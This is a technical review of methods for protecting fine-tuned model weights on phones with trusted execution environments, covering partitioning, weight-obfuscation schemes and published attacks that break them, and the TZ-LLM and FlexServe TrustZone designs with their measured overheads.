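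Rules that choose layers by their depth or the size of their weights look particularly weak for language models. *SecureInfer* (2025) argues that these models hold sensitive information throughout their structure, including the tables that represent words, the layers that relate words to one another and any weights added by fine-tuning. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes recent systems that divide the model differently, keeping the computationally light non-linear steps in the TEE and running the linear layers outside it with disguised weights.

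TEESlice suits language models that a company has adapted from a public one. LoRA, a common way to adapt models, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, which can be up to 10,000 times smaller than the model and can serve as the private slices. Zhang and colleagues first tried TEESlice on BART, an older language model, using three text-classification tasks. Surrogates averaged 55.5 percent accuracy, compared with 56.1 percent for the black-box attack and 81.5 percent with no protection. Li and colleagues extended the method to large language models with LoRA and report the same level of protection as hiding the whole model. The method protects what the company added, which may be all it owns.

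Some researchers have concluded that the whole model should go inside the trusted execution environment. In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) reject partitioning because of Zhang and colleagues' findings. Hamed Haddadi, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on DarkneTZ. They instead rely on a newer Arm design that can protect memory in small pages and assign it while the device is running, so a model does not have to fit in a small block reserved at start-up.

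## Can weights be disguised and computed on outside the secure world?

A vendor can also store disguised weights outside the secure world, a technique called weight obfuscation. The TEE gives the phone's accelerator an altered copy of the weights, the accelerator does the heavy multiplication, and the TEE corrects the result. The disguise must hide the weights but take little computation to undo. Researchers have broken most of the low-computation disguises published so far.

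A linear layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W to produce Y = XW. Such multiplications make up about two thirds of a language model's computation, according to *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025). Another quarter is attention, which multiplies activations by each other and uses no weights. Most designs send both kinds of work to the accelerator and run the rest in the TEE.

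These studies usually assume that the device's owner runs the software normally but records everything the accelerator receives. The owner also has the public model the vendor started from and a small amount of labelled data from querying the app, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack on partitioned models.

### A random mask hides the weights but saves no work

Suppose the TEE adds a matrix of random numbers, R, to the weights and releases only the sum. The accelerator then returns:

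X(W + R) = XW + XR

The TEE has to subtract XR to get the right answer. R is as large as W and has no pattern that would speed up the multiplication, so computing XR takes as much work as computing XW. A typical layer in BERT-Base, a small language model, has 768 × 768 weights and needs 589,824 multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word). The TEE would need the same number to remove the mask, so it saves no work by having the layer run outside. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues call this method "self-defeating".

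Slalom, a 2019 design by Tramèr and Boneh, avoids the problem because it hides the inputs instead of the weights. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), Slalom's TEE adds a mask R to the input X, sends X + R to the GPU, and subtracts RW from the result, where W is the weights. The TEE can compute RW in advance because it does not depend on the user's data. If the mask were on the weights, the TEE would have to subtract XR, which it cannot compute until the user supplies X. Slalom must also use a new R for each input, because reusing R would reveal the difference between two inputs.

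Slalom checks the GPU's work with Freivalds' algorithm. To test whether Y = XW, the TEE picks a random vector s and compares Ys with X(Ws). A wrong Y almost always fails the test, and multiplying by a vector takes much less computation than recomputing XW.

Slalom-style designs don't directly help a model vendor, because the GPU has access to the weights, as *SpliTEE* (2026) explains. Later systems still split the work between the TEE and an accelerator, but disguise the weights too. ShadowNet (2023) shuffles and rescales them and adds a dense mask. To reduce the TEE's work in removing that mask, it has the accelerator compute the mask's effect. This requires giving the accelerator some information about the mask, which Zhou and colleagues say helps an attacker.

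### Four cheaper disguises

Zhou and colleagues found that the weight disguises in seven published designs use only four basic operations. In the table, X has m rows, one for each token, and W is an n × n matrix. The original multiplication takes m × n² steps.

| Disguise | What the TEE releases | How the TEE corrects the result | Cost of correction | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation | WΠ, the columns in a secret order | Puts the outputs back in order | Copying only | TransLinkGuard |
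| Scaling | WD, each column multiplied by a secret number | Divides each output by that number | m × n divisions | SOTER, TSQP |
| Sparse mask | W + S, where S is mostly zeros | Subtracts XS | m × the number of non-zero entries in S | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ, where A and B have only r columns each | Subtracts (XA)Bᵀ | About 2 × m × n × r multiplications | LoRO |

A low-rank mask can change every weight even though it is built from few numbers. At rank 1, A and B are single columns of 768 numbers, and multiplying them together fills all 589,824 positions in the mask. To remove the mask's effect, the TEE multiplies X by A, which gives one number per token, and then multiplies that number by each entry of B. This takes 1,536 multiplications per token, about 0.3 percent of the number needed to multiply X by the full weight matrix.

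These corrections take little time compared with running the layer in the TEE, but they take longer than the GPU's multiplication. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, the GPU took about 0.2 milliseconds to multiply 768 tokens by one BERT-Base layer. Undoing the scaling took 0.9 milliseconds, removing a rank-1 mask took 3.1, and undoing a permutation took 4.1. Undoing a permutation involves no arithmetic, but moving that much data is slow.

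### Column directions give the weights away

A small example shows what permutation and scaling fail to hide. Take a layer with two inputs and three outputs, where each output has its own column of weights:

- Original columns: (3, 4), (1, 1), (0, 2)
- After shuffling: (0, 2), (3, 4), (1, 1)
- After scaling by 0.5, 2 and 3: (0, 1), (6, 8), (3, 3)

For the input (1, 2), the accelerator returns 2, 22 and 9. The TEE divides these by 0.5, 2 and 3 to get 4, 11 and 3, then restores the order to get 11, 3 and 4, which are the correct outputs.

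Each column can be pictured as an arrow. The disguised column (6, 8) is twice as long as (3, 4) but points in the same direction. Scaling by positive numbers changes the arrows' lengths and shuffling changes their order, but neither changes any arrow's direction.

An attacker can use the directions to identify columns because fine-tuning a public model changes its weights only slightly. If the public model has a column (3.1, 3.9), the attacker can see that (6, 8) probably came from it. Unrelated columns often point in similar directions by chance in two dimensions, but they rarely do in a real layer with 768 dimensions, where they are usually almost at right angles.

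Wang, Dong and colleagues measured this using cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The average distance between a private column and the public column it came from was 0.0006, and the distance to the next closest public column was 0.80.

Their attack, ArrowMatch, uses these directions to match the columns, then trains the resulting surrogate on a little data to correct the lengths. They tested it on five designs (SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet), using four models and seven datasets. ArrowMatch put more than 99 percent of the columns back in the right place. Its surrogates were on average 1.67 times as accurate as those from a black-box attack. When the attacker had all the weights, the figure was 1.70. For an image classifier protected by ShadowNet and trained on CIFAR-100, ArrowMatch's surrogate reached 89.5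 percent accuracy, while the black-box surrogate reached 44.1 percent.

Some of these designs had looked safe because earlier tests used a weaker attack, which loaded the disguised weights unchanged and trained from there. On the same classifier, that attack reached only 1.2 percent. Disguised weights are a worse starting point for training than the public model, but that is weak evidence about whether an attacker can remove the disguise.

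TSQP tries to prevent this matching by training the private model to differ from the public one. The defense helped only slightly, because the model loses accuracy if it moves too far from its starting point. The attack also worked on models adapted with LoRA.

### ArrowCloak adds a hidden direction

The *Game of Arrows* paper also proposes a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions by adding some multiple of a secret vector v to every column before shuffling them:

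released column = p × original column + q × v

The numbers p and q vary from column to column, but v is the same for the whole layer. Suppose v is (3, 6). With p = 2 and q = 1, the column (3, 4) becomes (6, 8) + (3, 6) = (9, 14), which points in a new direction. For the input (1, 2), the accelerator returns 37. The TEE computes v's contribution, 15, subtracts it, and halves the remaining 22 to get 11. Because every column contains a multiple of the same v, the TEE has to multiply the input by v only once per layer.

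When ArrowCloak protected a model, ArrowMatch's surrogates were on average only 1.10 times as accurate as black-box ones. Wang, Dong and colleagues also measured ArrowCloak's speed on a desktop with Intel's SGX and an Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card. The table gives the time per input in milliseconds.

| Design | ViT-Base (images) | GPT2-Base (text) | GPT2-XL (text) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole model in the TEE | 778 | 1,779 | 23,290 |
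| ArrowCloak | 324 | 725 | 6,394 |
| ShadowNet | 305 | 670 | 6,042 |
| Slalom, which does not hide the weights | 227 | 485 | 4,341 |

ArrowCloak was 2.4 to 3.6 times as fast as running everything in the TEE, and the gain was largest for the largest model. Correcting the results took 41 percent of its time, and moving data took another 20 percent. On a phone with TrustZone, each protected layer would also require switches between worlds.

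### The argument from a hard lattice problem

Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that recovering ArrowCloak's weights is as hard as learning with errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much of lattice-based cryptography. In LWE, an attacker knows A and B in the equation below and has to find the secret S:

B = AS + E (mod q)

A is random, E consists of small random errors, and "mod q" means that numbers wrap round when they reach q. Ordinary algebra would reveal S if there were no errors, but cryptographers believe that adding them makes S hard to recover for suitable choices of the parameters.

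ArrowCloak's weights satisfy an equation with a similar shape:

public weights = released weights × secret matrix + (public weights − private weights)

Here the secret matrix is the one that would undo the disguise, and the changes made by fine-tuning play the part of the errors.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows why ArrowCloak's resemblance to LWE proves nothing about its security. Showing that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE would require proving that any method for breaking ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Wang, Dong and colleagues instead rewrite ArrowCloak as an LWE problem, but an easy problem can take the same form as a hard one. For example, factoring 6 is easy even though factoring some very large numbers is hard.

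The rewriting also contains an arithmetic mistake. LWE uses whole numbers, so *Game of Arrows* multiplies every matrix by a large constant and rounds the results. The two sides of the equation then no longer match, because one side has a product of two scaled matrices, which includes the constant twice, while the other side includes it only once.

LWE also requires A to be uniformly random and E to be independent of it, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the private weights. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning changes at least followed the bell-shaped distribution that the argument assumes. They did in all 73 layers of a BERT model, but in only 1 of 48 layers of an image classifier and in none of the 256 layers tested across two image generators.

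### Why one shared direction leaks

A failed proof alone does not give an attacker the weights, but Liu, Ouyang and colleagues also found a practical weakness, which they exploit in an attack called ArrowRevelio, published in August 2026. Every column in a layer contains some multiple of v, so the columns vary far more along v than in any other direction. An attacker can see this pattern by looking at all the columns together, and shuffling does not hide it.

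An attacker who knows the direction of v can ignore it and compare the private columns with the public ones in the remaining dimensions. In BERT-Base, this leaves 767 of 768 dimensions, in which the columns still line up. In the three models where the researchers checked the estimated direction, it was never more than 0.032 degrees from the true one.

ArrowRevelio matched 99.92 to 100 percent of the hidden columns in six tests covering text and image classification, image segmentation and image generation. Unlike ArrowMatch, it needed no queries and no training data. The attack on BERT-Base took under 12 seconds. The recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points. Recovery was less exact for the image generators, whose pictures kept the main subject but differed in details such as accessories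 and background patterns.

The bell-curve condition does not protect against this leak. The attack succeeded on BERT, whose layers all met the condition, and on an artificial model that the researchers built with bell-shaped changes.

An obvious response is to add several secret directions instead of one. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues tried this with BERT-Base trained on SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The last column compares the arithmetic the TEE needs to remove the mask with the arithmetic it would need to run all the protected multiplications itself.

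| Secret directions (rank) | Columns matched | Agreement with the original model | Correction work in the TEE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

The copy recovered at rank 512 was useless, since random guessing between the two possible answers would also agree with the original about half the time. But at that rank the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without an accelerator. At rank 256 it does half as much, and the copy still retains some of the original's ability. An attacker who also trained the copy on queried data might do better than these figures suggest.

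### A common weakness in the cheap disguises

Xiong, Sun and colleagues, in *LoRO* (2025), found a statistical weakness in earlier designs and addressed it by covering every weight with a low-rank mask. They reported an average delay of 1.49 times that of unprotected inference, compared with 112 times for running the model in the TEE. In their tests, a thief's relative accuracy was 0.94, compared with at least 3.37 for earlier designs.

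LoRO did not withstand Collapse, an attack that Zhou and colleagues published in September 2026. Instead of looking for a flaw in each design, they proved that any combination of the four cheap operations can be written in one form:

released weights = (W + S + L) D Π

S is a sparse mask, L is a low-rank mask, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. Scaling and shuffling never mix columns, a sparse mask leaves most of the weights unchanged, and a low-rank mask affects only a few directions. An attacker can still largely recover the original column directions when all four are used together, so combining disguises that take little computation adds less protection than one might expect.

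Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak and the combined form. The models had up to 1.5 billion weights and performed ten classification tasks in total.

| What the attacker has | Average accuracy of the copy |
| --- | --- |
| Public model and a little data (black-box) | 62.5% |
| Weights disguised by ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| Weights disguised by LoRO | 90.6% |
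| Weights disguised by all four operations | 90.0% |
| All the private weights | 91.1% |

The researchers ran each attack once per setting, but the gap from the black-box result is too large and consistent to be chance. They tested only how each design transforms the weights, so other parts of a complete system might still slow an attacker.

Collapse also casts doubt on the practice of regularly replacing secret masks, which several designs use to stop an attacker from studying one mask for long. Each replacement releases another disguised copy of the same weights, and comparing the copies helps to separate the masks from the weights. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn that changing the masks more often can make theft easier. Keeping one disguise does not solve the problem either, since NNSplitter, TSQP and TransLinkGuard use fixed disguises and also failed.

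### Noise that the TEE reuses

Some designs hide activations as well as weights. TransLinkGuard must do this because its TEE shuffles activations to match the shuffled weights, and an attacker who saw the activations before and after shuffling could work out the order. The TEE therefore adds random noise first. After the accelerator multiplies the result by the weights, the TEE subtracts the noise's effect, as in Slalom.

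Computing the effect of fresh noise requires a full multiplication by the weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a shortcut. When the system starts, the TEE creates a small set of noise vectors and computes their effects. For each input, it mixes these vectors in random proportions and mixes their effects in the same proportions.

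The resulting noise is less random than it looks. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the TEE has stored two noise vectors, (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). In both vectors, subtracting twice the first number and the third number from the second gives zero. The same is true of every mixture of the two. An attacker who does this calculation on the masked activation gets the same result as on the original, because the noise cancels out. A real activation has thousands of numbers, and a small set of noise vectors leaves most such combinations exposed.

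Saini and colleagues used this weakness to recover the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, and they report that the attack scales to models with 405 billion weights. The attack applies to versions of TransLinkGuard that take the shortcut, which Saini and colleagues consider necessary for large language models.

SOTER and TSQP have a similar problem in how they check the accelerator's results. They mix test inputs with known answers into the real inputs, but they build all the tests from the same ten stored vectors, so an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, return correct results for them and tamper with everything else.

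A TEE could avoid the flaw by using each noise vector only once, but it would need a constant supply of new vectors and would have to compute the effect of each one. *SLIP* (2024) divides each weight matrix between a secure processor and an ordinary one, and claims a proof of security. It masks activations with noise whose effect it calculates in advance, so the device also needs time and memory to prepare that noise.

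### Models without a public starting point

Most of these attacks need the public model that the vendor fine-tuned. When Liu, Ouyang and colleagues gave ArrowRevelio a separately trained version of GPT-2 instead, it matched only 0.09 percent of the columns. The resulting copy was 52 percent accurate on a two-answer task, little better than guessing.

A vendor gains little by keeping the name of the public model secret, because an attacker can use the layer shapes to narrow the possibilities and then test the remaining candidates. In the GPT-2 experiment, a score for how clearly the columns matched was 0.80 for the right model and 0.01 for the other candidate.

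Disguises that need little computation may therefore work better for a company that trains its model from scratch, as Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest. There is little evidence for this, because most researchers have studied fine-tuned models. Training from scratch would not fix the weakness caused by reusing noise, since Saini and colleagues' attack needs no public model.

### Newer designs with stronger mixing

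One way to hide column directions is to mix columns so that each released column combines several originals. GroupCover, a 2024 design, does this within groups of columns, but Wang, Dong and colleagues left it out of their attack tests because of its high overhead in the TEE. GroupCover groups columns that are close to each other, so Zhou and colleagues suspect that the public model could help an attacker guess which columns belong together.

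Zhou and colleagues propose a version that needs less computation. It combines only two columns at a time and mixes the rows in the same way, using a pattern that also takes little computation to undo. Against this scheme, Collapse's copies were on average no more accurate than black-box ones, but the results varied, and one copy of a small Qwen model was 1.31 times as accurate as its black-box equivalent.

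Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the scheme is secure in general, because they tested it only against Collapse and did not adapt the attack to the new mixing. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack it was designed to stop, but a different attack broke it a year later. The prototype from Zhou and colleagues is also slow, taking 903 milliseconds for one of BERT-Base's 12 blocks. The GPU takes only 5 of those milliseconds, and the TEE's work and data transfers take the rest.

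*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice between slow schemes with security guarantees and fast but insecure ones. MOSAIC, which Chiang and colleagues released in July 2026, belongs to the slower group. Its security is based on LWE and a related problem, according to a short notice from zkSecurity. Chiang and colleagues also questioned ArrowCloak's use of LWE, independently of Liu, Ouyang and colleagues.

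*Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports tests of MOSAIC on one trusted and three untrusted Nvidia H200 server GPUs. MOSAIC needed three untrusted GPUs because its masked weights took up about 290 gigabytes. The model had roughly 70 billion weights, so each took about 4 bytes, twice the usual 16-bit size. At that size, even an 8-billion-weight model would need about 32 gigabytes, more memory than most phones have. The untrusted GPUs took 479 milliseconds to produce each token, or about two tokens per second. This setup also relies on a trusted GPU, which a phone with TrustZone does not normally provide.

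Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, try to make strong mixing affordable by removing the mask only once, at the end. The TEE multiplies each weight matrix by random matrices on both sides before releasing it. The principle is easiest to see for a linear layer with random matrices P and Q:

(XP)(P⁻¹WQ) = XWQ

P cancels out, but Q still disguises the result. The next layer's released weights can begin with Q⁻¹, which removes Q, and apply a new mask. The TEE then handles only the first input and the final output, so a classification needs two exchanges with the TEE however many layers the model has.

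Non-linear steps are harder because they do not work correctly on mixed values. For example, a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero turns 3 and −2 into 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Adding 3 and −2 first gives 1, which the layer leaves unchanged. Amulet handles such steps by placing the values in a larger matrix, disguising and shuffling that matrix, and then shrinking the result back.

In tests on models from ResNet-18 to GPT-2, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, and was 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the TEE. Mao and colleagues also offer a proof that the released model reveals nothing about the original weights, even to an attacker who can send unlimited queries. If the proof is correct, Amulet avoids the leaks that defeated the disguises that needed less computation. ArrowCloak's security argument failed, so a vendor would want independent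 cryptographers to check Amulet's proof before relying on it.

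## Can the secure world be given gigabytes of memory and an AI accelerator?

A vendor would not need to disguise weights if the secure world could borrow the phone's accelerator and enough memory for the whole model. Two designs from 2026, TZ-LLM and FlexServe, do this for language models with up to 8 billion weights. Both designs usually come close to the speed of an unprotected model that loads from storage, but have run only on development boards.

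### What the simplest design costs

Wang and colleagues, who built TZ-LLM, first timed a plain version on an Orange Pi 5 Plus board with 16 gigabytes of memory. In this version, a trusted application starts for each prompt, obtains memory, reads and decrypts the model, and runs it on the CPU. The table shows the times for Llama-3-8B, stored at 8 bits per weight, with a 512-token prompt.

| Step | Seconds |
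| --- | --- |
| Start the inference software | 2.31 |
| Obtain 8.1 GB of memory for the weights | 4.18 |
| Obtain memory for activations and other working data | 0.17 |
| Read the weights from storage | 4.05 |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.89 |
| Process the prompt | 164.56 |

The first five steps add 11.6 seconds. More than half of that goes to starting the software and reading the file, which any app that loads a model on demand has to do. TrustZone adds the rest, mainly for decrypting the weights and finding memory it can protect, which together take about 5 seconds. Keeping the model in secure memory permanently would avoid the whole delay but take up half of this board's memory.

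Processing the prompt takes far longer. The board's neural processing unit (NPU) does it 12.5 times as fast as the processor cores, which would cut 164 seconds to about 13. The NPU is only 1.3 times as fast at writing the answer, because the model can process a prompt's tokens together but must write its answer one token at a time, which leaves most of the NPU idle. An NPU therefore mainly shortens the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer.

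### Why a large block of memory is slow to obtain

TrustZone's address space controller protects only a few contiguous blocks of memory. Linux can provide such blocks through its Contiguous Memory Allocator, which reserves an area when the device starts. Until a block is needed, apps can use the area, but only for pages that Linux can move.

When the trusted operating system needs the area, Linux has to empty it. For each page in use, Linux finds a free page elsewhere, copies the data there and updates the app's page table. Eight gigabytes contain about two million 4-kilobyte pages, so this can take several seconds. The delay is small if most of the area is already free.

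*FlexServe* reports a longer time than Wang and colleagues, measured on a board with a similar chip and 16 gigabytes of memory. With 8 gigabytes already in use, obtaining another 8 gigabytes took 6.44 seconds as one unbroken block and 0.56 seconds as scattered pages. Phones often have this much memory in use. A OnePlus 12 with 16 gigabytes had 8.83 gigabytes in use just after starting, before anyone opened an app.

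### Why the accelerator's driver should stay outside

An accelerator needs a driver, the software that sends it work. The Linux driver for the Orange Pi's NPU depends on Linux's own code for managing memory, power and interrupts. Wang and colleagues estimate that the driver and the code it needs come to more than 60,000 lines. The trusted operating system they used has 17,000, so adding all of this code would more than quadruple its size. A flaw in any of it could expose the secure world.

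Having one full driver in each world would also be slow. Each time the NPU switched between worlds, the other world's driver would have to set it up again, which takes 32 milliseconds. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so even one switch per layer would add about a second to every token.

Earlier designs partly solved the problem. *SecDeep* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues) permanently assigned accelerators to the secure world, according to Wang and colleagues. This avoids the switching, but the camera and other ordinary apps can no longer use the accelerators.

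*StrongBox* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) leaves the graphics processor (GPU) driver in Linux and adds 1,366 lines of code to the secure monitor. When a protected job is ready, this code stops Linux from reaching the GPU's registers, checks the job's program and page table, decrypts its data and starts the job. Afterwards it encrypts the results and returns the GPU to Linux. The overhead was 4.70 to 15.26 percent on an Arm Juno R2 board.

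StrongBox reserves 256 megabytes for protected jobs. That is plenty for the small image classifiers that Deng and colleagues tested, but Llama-3-8B needs about thirty times as much. Wang and colleagues also object that, under StrongBox, the software that runs the model stays in the normal world, where an attacker can tamper with it.

A third approach needs no GPU driver in the secure world. A neural network usually sends the GPU the same sequence of commands for every input. Developers can therefore run the model once with the full GPU software, record every exchange between the processor and the GPU, and have the secure world repeat them with new data. *GPUReplay* (2021) describes a replay program for TrustZone with about 1,000 lines of code, compared with 45,000 for the same GPU's driver.

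The recording has to come from the same model of GPU, and *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2021) counts about 80 models in current mobile chips. Its solution is to run the GPU software on a cloud server while the GPU stays in the customer's phone, under the secure world's control. The server never receives the machine-learning model's weights or the user's data, because it only needs to know which commands the software sends and how the GPU responds.

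Recording even a small digit classifier involves about 2,800 register accesses, and sending each one separately over a mobile network took 117 seconds. Park and Lin's system sends the accesses in batches and predicts most of the GPU's responses, which cut recording times to 10 to 40 seconds for a range of models. Each phone has to record a model only once. Replaying a recording took 25 percent less time than running the model normally, because the phone no longer had to run the GPU software.

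Replay suits image classifiers, whose inputs are always the same size. It would probably be more awkward for language models, because prompts vary in length and the amount of data to process grows with each token.

### How TZ-LLM enlarges secure memory

Wang and colleagues presented TZ-LLM at EuroSys, a computer systems conference, in April 2026. It still uses the address space controller and needs unbroken blocks of memory, but it enlarges and shrinks those blocks while the device runs.

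TZ-LLM uses two of the controller's ranges. One holds the weights. The other holds activations and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for earlier tokens that saves the model from recomputing them. To load part of the model, TZ-LLM works in this order:

1. The trusted operating system asks Linux for more memory, which must be directly next to the block it already has.
2. Linux reads encrypted weights from storage straight into the new memory, which is still unprotected.
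3. The trusted operating system moves the end of the protected range so that it covers the new memory.
4. The trusted application checks the weights and decrypts them where they are.

Linux can read the new memory during the second step, but the memory holds only encrypted data at that point. Loading the file before protecting the memory saves time and space, because Linux would otherwise have to put the file in a temporary buffer for the secure world to copy.

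The trusted operating system returns memory by erasing the weights at the end of the block and moving the boundary back. The layers are always stored in order, from first to last, so TZ-LLM can release any number of them without leaving a gap.

### Loading one layer while computing another

A language model normally runs its layers in a fixed order, and each layer needs only its own weights. TZ-LLM can therefore start computing as soon as the first layer is ready. While the NPU works on that layer, the processor cores can decrypt the second and the storage chip can deliver the third.

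The processor cores are the most contested resource, because they move pages for Linux, decrypt weights, and compute some steps that the NPU does not handle, such as attention. TZ-LLM gives priority to any computation that is ready to run. If there is none, the cores prepare the earliest layer that is still waiting. TZ-LLM also divides memory allocation and decryption into small pieces, so that a core can switch to more urgent work partway through.

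Overlapping the steps cut the time to first token by up to 31.7 percent, and making them interruptible cut it by up to another 16.2 percent. Wang and colleagues calculated the shortest time any schedule could achieve on the same hardware, and TZ-LLM took at most 10.4 percent longer.

No schedule can remove the wait for the first layer to load. TZ-LLM therefore keeps some early layers in secure memory after it finishes an answer, as long as Linux does not need the space. Keeping more layers shortens the delay before the next answer, but has little further benefit once the remaining layers can load as fast as the NPU uses them.

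This works less well for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. TZ-LLM cannot predict which weights the model will use, so it loads them all.

### How TZ-LLM shares the NPU

TZ-LLM leaves the full NPU driver in Linux, where it manages power and decides whose job runs next. The secure world has a second driver of about 1,000 lines that only starts protected jobs and detects when they finish. A protected job runs as follows:

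1. The small driver puts the job's commands and data in secure memory and sends Linux an empty placeholder.
2. Linux queues the placeholder among the jobs from ordinary apps. When its turn comes, Linux hands over the NPU with a secure monitor call.
3. The small driver blocks Linux's access to the NPU's registers and directs the NPU's interrupts to the secure world.
4. The driver waits for any earlier job to finish, then gives the NPU access to the secure memory that the protected job uses.
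5. The driver checks that this is the job it expects and starts it. When the job finishes, it returns the NPU to Linux, which discards the placeholder.

The small driver has to wait for the earlier job to finish before it opens secure memory. Otherwise, an attacker could use that job to copy the weights into ordinary memory.

Because the Linux driver stays active, the NPU does not need the 32-millisecond set-up at each switch. Wang and colleagues tested this by running an object detector or an image classifier on the NPU alongside a language model. Sharing the NPU between the two worlds slowed these apps by at most 3.8 percent more than sharing it within the normal world.

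### How fast TZ-LLM runs

The researchers tested four language models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, and filled much of the board's memory beforehand to make allocation slow. The table compares TZ-LLM with the plain secure-world version and with two unprotected versions that also use the NPU. They measured the times to first token on three sets of realistic prompts: conversations, chat summaries and instructions for operating apps.

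| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Speed of later tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain secure-world version | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| Unprotected model, loaded from storage | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Unprotected model, already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer for summaries and instructions, 2.5–3.7 times as long for conversations | 1.3–4.9% slower |

Most of the gain over the plain version comes from the NPU, which by itself cut the time to first token by up to 87.2 percent. Comparing the protected model with an unprotected one loaded from storage is more informative, since few phones can keep a large model in memory all day. In that comparison, protection increased the time to first token most for medium-length prompts, by up to 55.3 percent at 128 tokens. With short prompts, reading from storage takes long enough to hide the extra work, and with long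 prompts, the NPU's computation does.

The conversations had short prompts, so loading the model made up most of the delay, and a model already in memory responded much faster. Keeping early layers in secure memory would reduce that difference.

At 512 tokens, TZ-LLM took 13.0 to 18.9 percent longer than a model already in memory. For Llama-3-8B, that suggests a wait of about 15 seconds, nearly all of it for computation an unprotected model would also need. A board with a faster NPU would shorten this wait.

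### How FlexServe hides scattered pages

FlexServe, released in March 2026, does not need a contiguous block of memory. It runs the model in the secure world but keeps the weights in ordinary memory, which secure software can also read. A small hypervisor hides those pages from Linux by removing them from the stage-2 page tables, the second layer of address translation.

A helper program in the normal world gets the memory from Linux as any app does, so the pages can be anywhere in RAM. Linux reads the encrypted weights into them, then the hypervisor hides the pages and the secure world decrypts the contents. Getting 8 gigabytes this way took 0.57 seconds and was about 11 times as fast as getting a contiguous block.

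When Linux runs short of memory, it tells the helper how many pages it needs back. The secure world selects which to release, usually starting with the model's last layers. FlexServe keeps these pages hidden and delays erasing them until Linux has a new use for them, because the new data will often overwrite the old anyway. The hypervisor makes sure that no old data is left before Linux can read the page. Returning 8 gigabytes took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.73 seconds for an unbroken block.

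Working in single pages also gives FlexServe finer control over what stays in memory. It can add space for the KV cache as a conversation grows, and can encrypt parts that the model has not used recently and move them to storage. Some apps use two models in turn, for example one to plan a task and another to carry it out. For these apps, FlexServe can release the last layers of the first model while it loads the second.

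For the NPU, FlexServe reuses Linux's driver instead of adding a small new one. During a protected job, the hypervisor hides the driver's code and data from the rest of Linux and lets only the driver use the NPU. Switching takes 0.21 milliseconds. An attacker who controlled Linux might have altered the driver beforehand, so the more important safeguard seems to be that the NPU can reach only hidden pages during a protected job, which prevents it from copying weights into memory that Linux can read.

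### How fast FlexServe runs

The tests used models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on a NanoPC-T6 board, which has the same chip as the board used for TZ-LLM. FlexServe's main comparison is with a version that also uses the NPU and overlaps loading with computation, but needs contiguous memory. The table gives averages for single models, with 8 gigabytes of memory already in use and no layers kept from earlier requests.

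| FlexServe compared with | Time to first token | Speed of later tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain secure-world version | 7.15 times as fast | 24.1% faster |
| Version with the NPU but unbroken memory | 1.85 times as fast | Similar |
| Unprotected model, loaded from storage | 4.4% longer | 3.0% slower |

The paper's headline figures for the first two rows are higher, at 10.05 and 2.44, but it does not explain how it calculated them. FlexServe's advantage also depends on how full the memory is. With no other load on the board, the version with unbroken memory was about as fast.

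FlexServe's speed advantage was larger when apps used several models. In ten simulated tasks, such as summarising a meeting or operating an app, it responded 2.94 times as fast on average as the version with unbroken memory, and up to 4.05 times as fast.

FlexServe also slowed other apps less while it was obtaining memory. The researchers ran a database that kept 3 gigabytes of data in memory while each system allocated 8 gigabytes in the background. The database took up to 1.31 times as long to respond with FlexServe, and up to 3.27 times as long when Linux had to clear an unbroken block of memory.

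### The disagreement over stage-2 page tables

Wang and colleagues rejected stage-2 page tables partly because the tables slow ordinary apps whenever protection is on, by 2.0 percent on average and up to 9.8 percent. Clearing a contiguous block of memory also slows other apps, by up to 6.7 percent in their tests, but only while the model is processing a prompt.

FlexServe's average slowdown was similar, at 2.46 percent on a standard set of processor tests. To avoid this slowdown, FlexServe switches off the second layer of translation when no protected model needs it. Before it does, code in the secure monitor records a hash of the hypervisor and its page tables. The monitor checks the hash when it switches protection back on, in case an attacker has changed them in the meantime. The check takes about 3 milliseconds.

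This is only a partial answer, because FlexServe can switch protection off only after it has released all its hidden memory, so the next request must load the entire model again. If a phone keeps early layers in memory between requests, the slowdown lasts as long as they stay there. Wang and colleagues had already pointed out this trade-off. Switching protection off works well for somebody who uses the model a few times a day, but it helps less if an assistant runs the model every few minutes.

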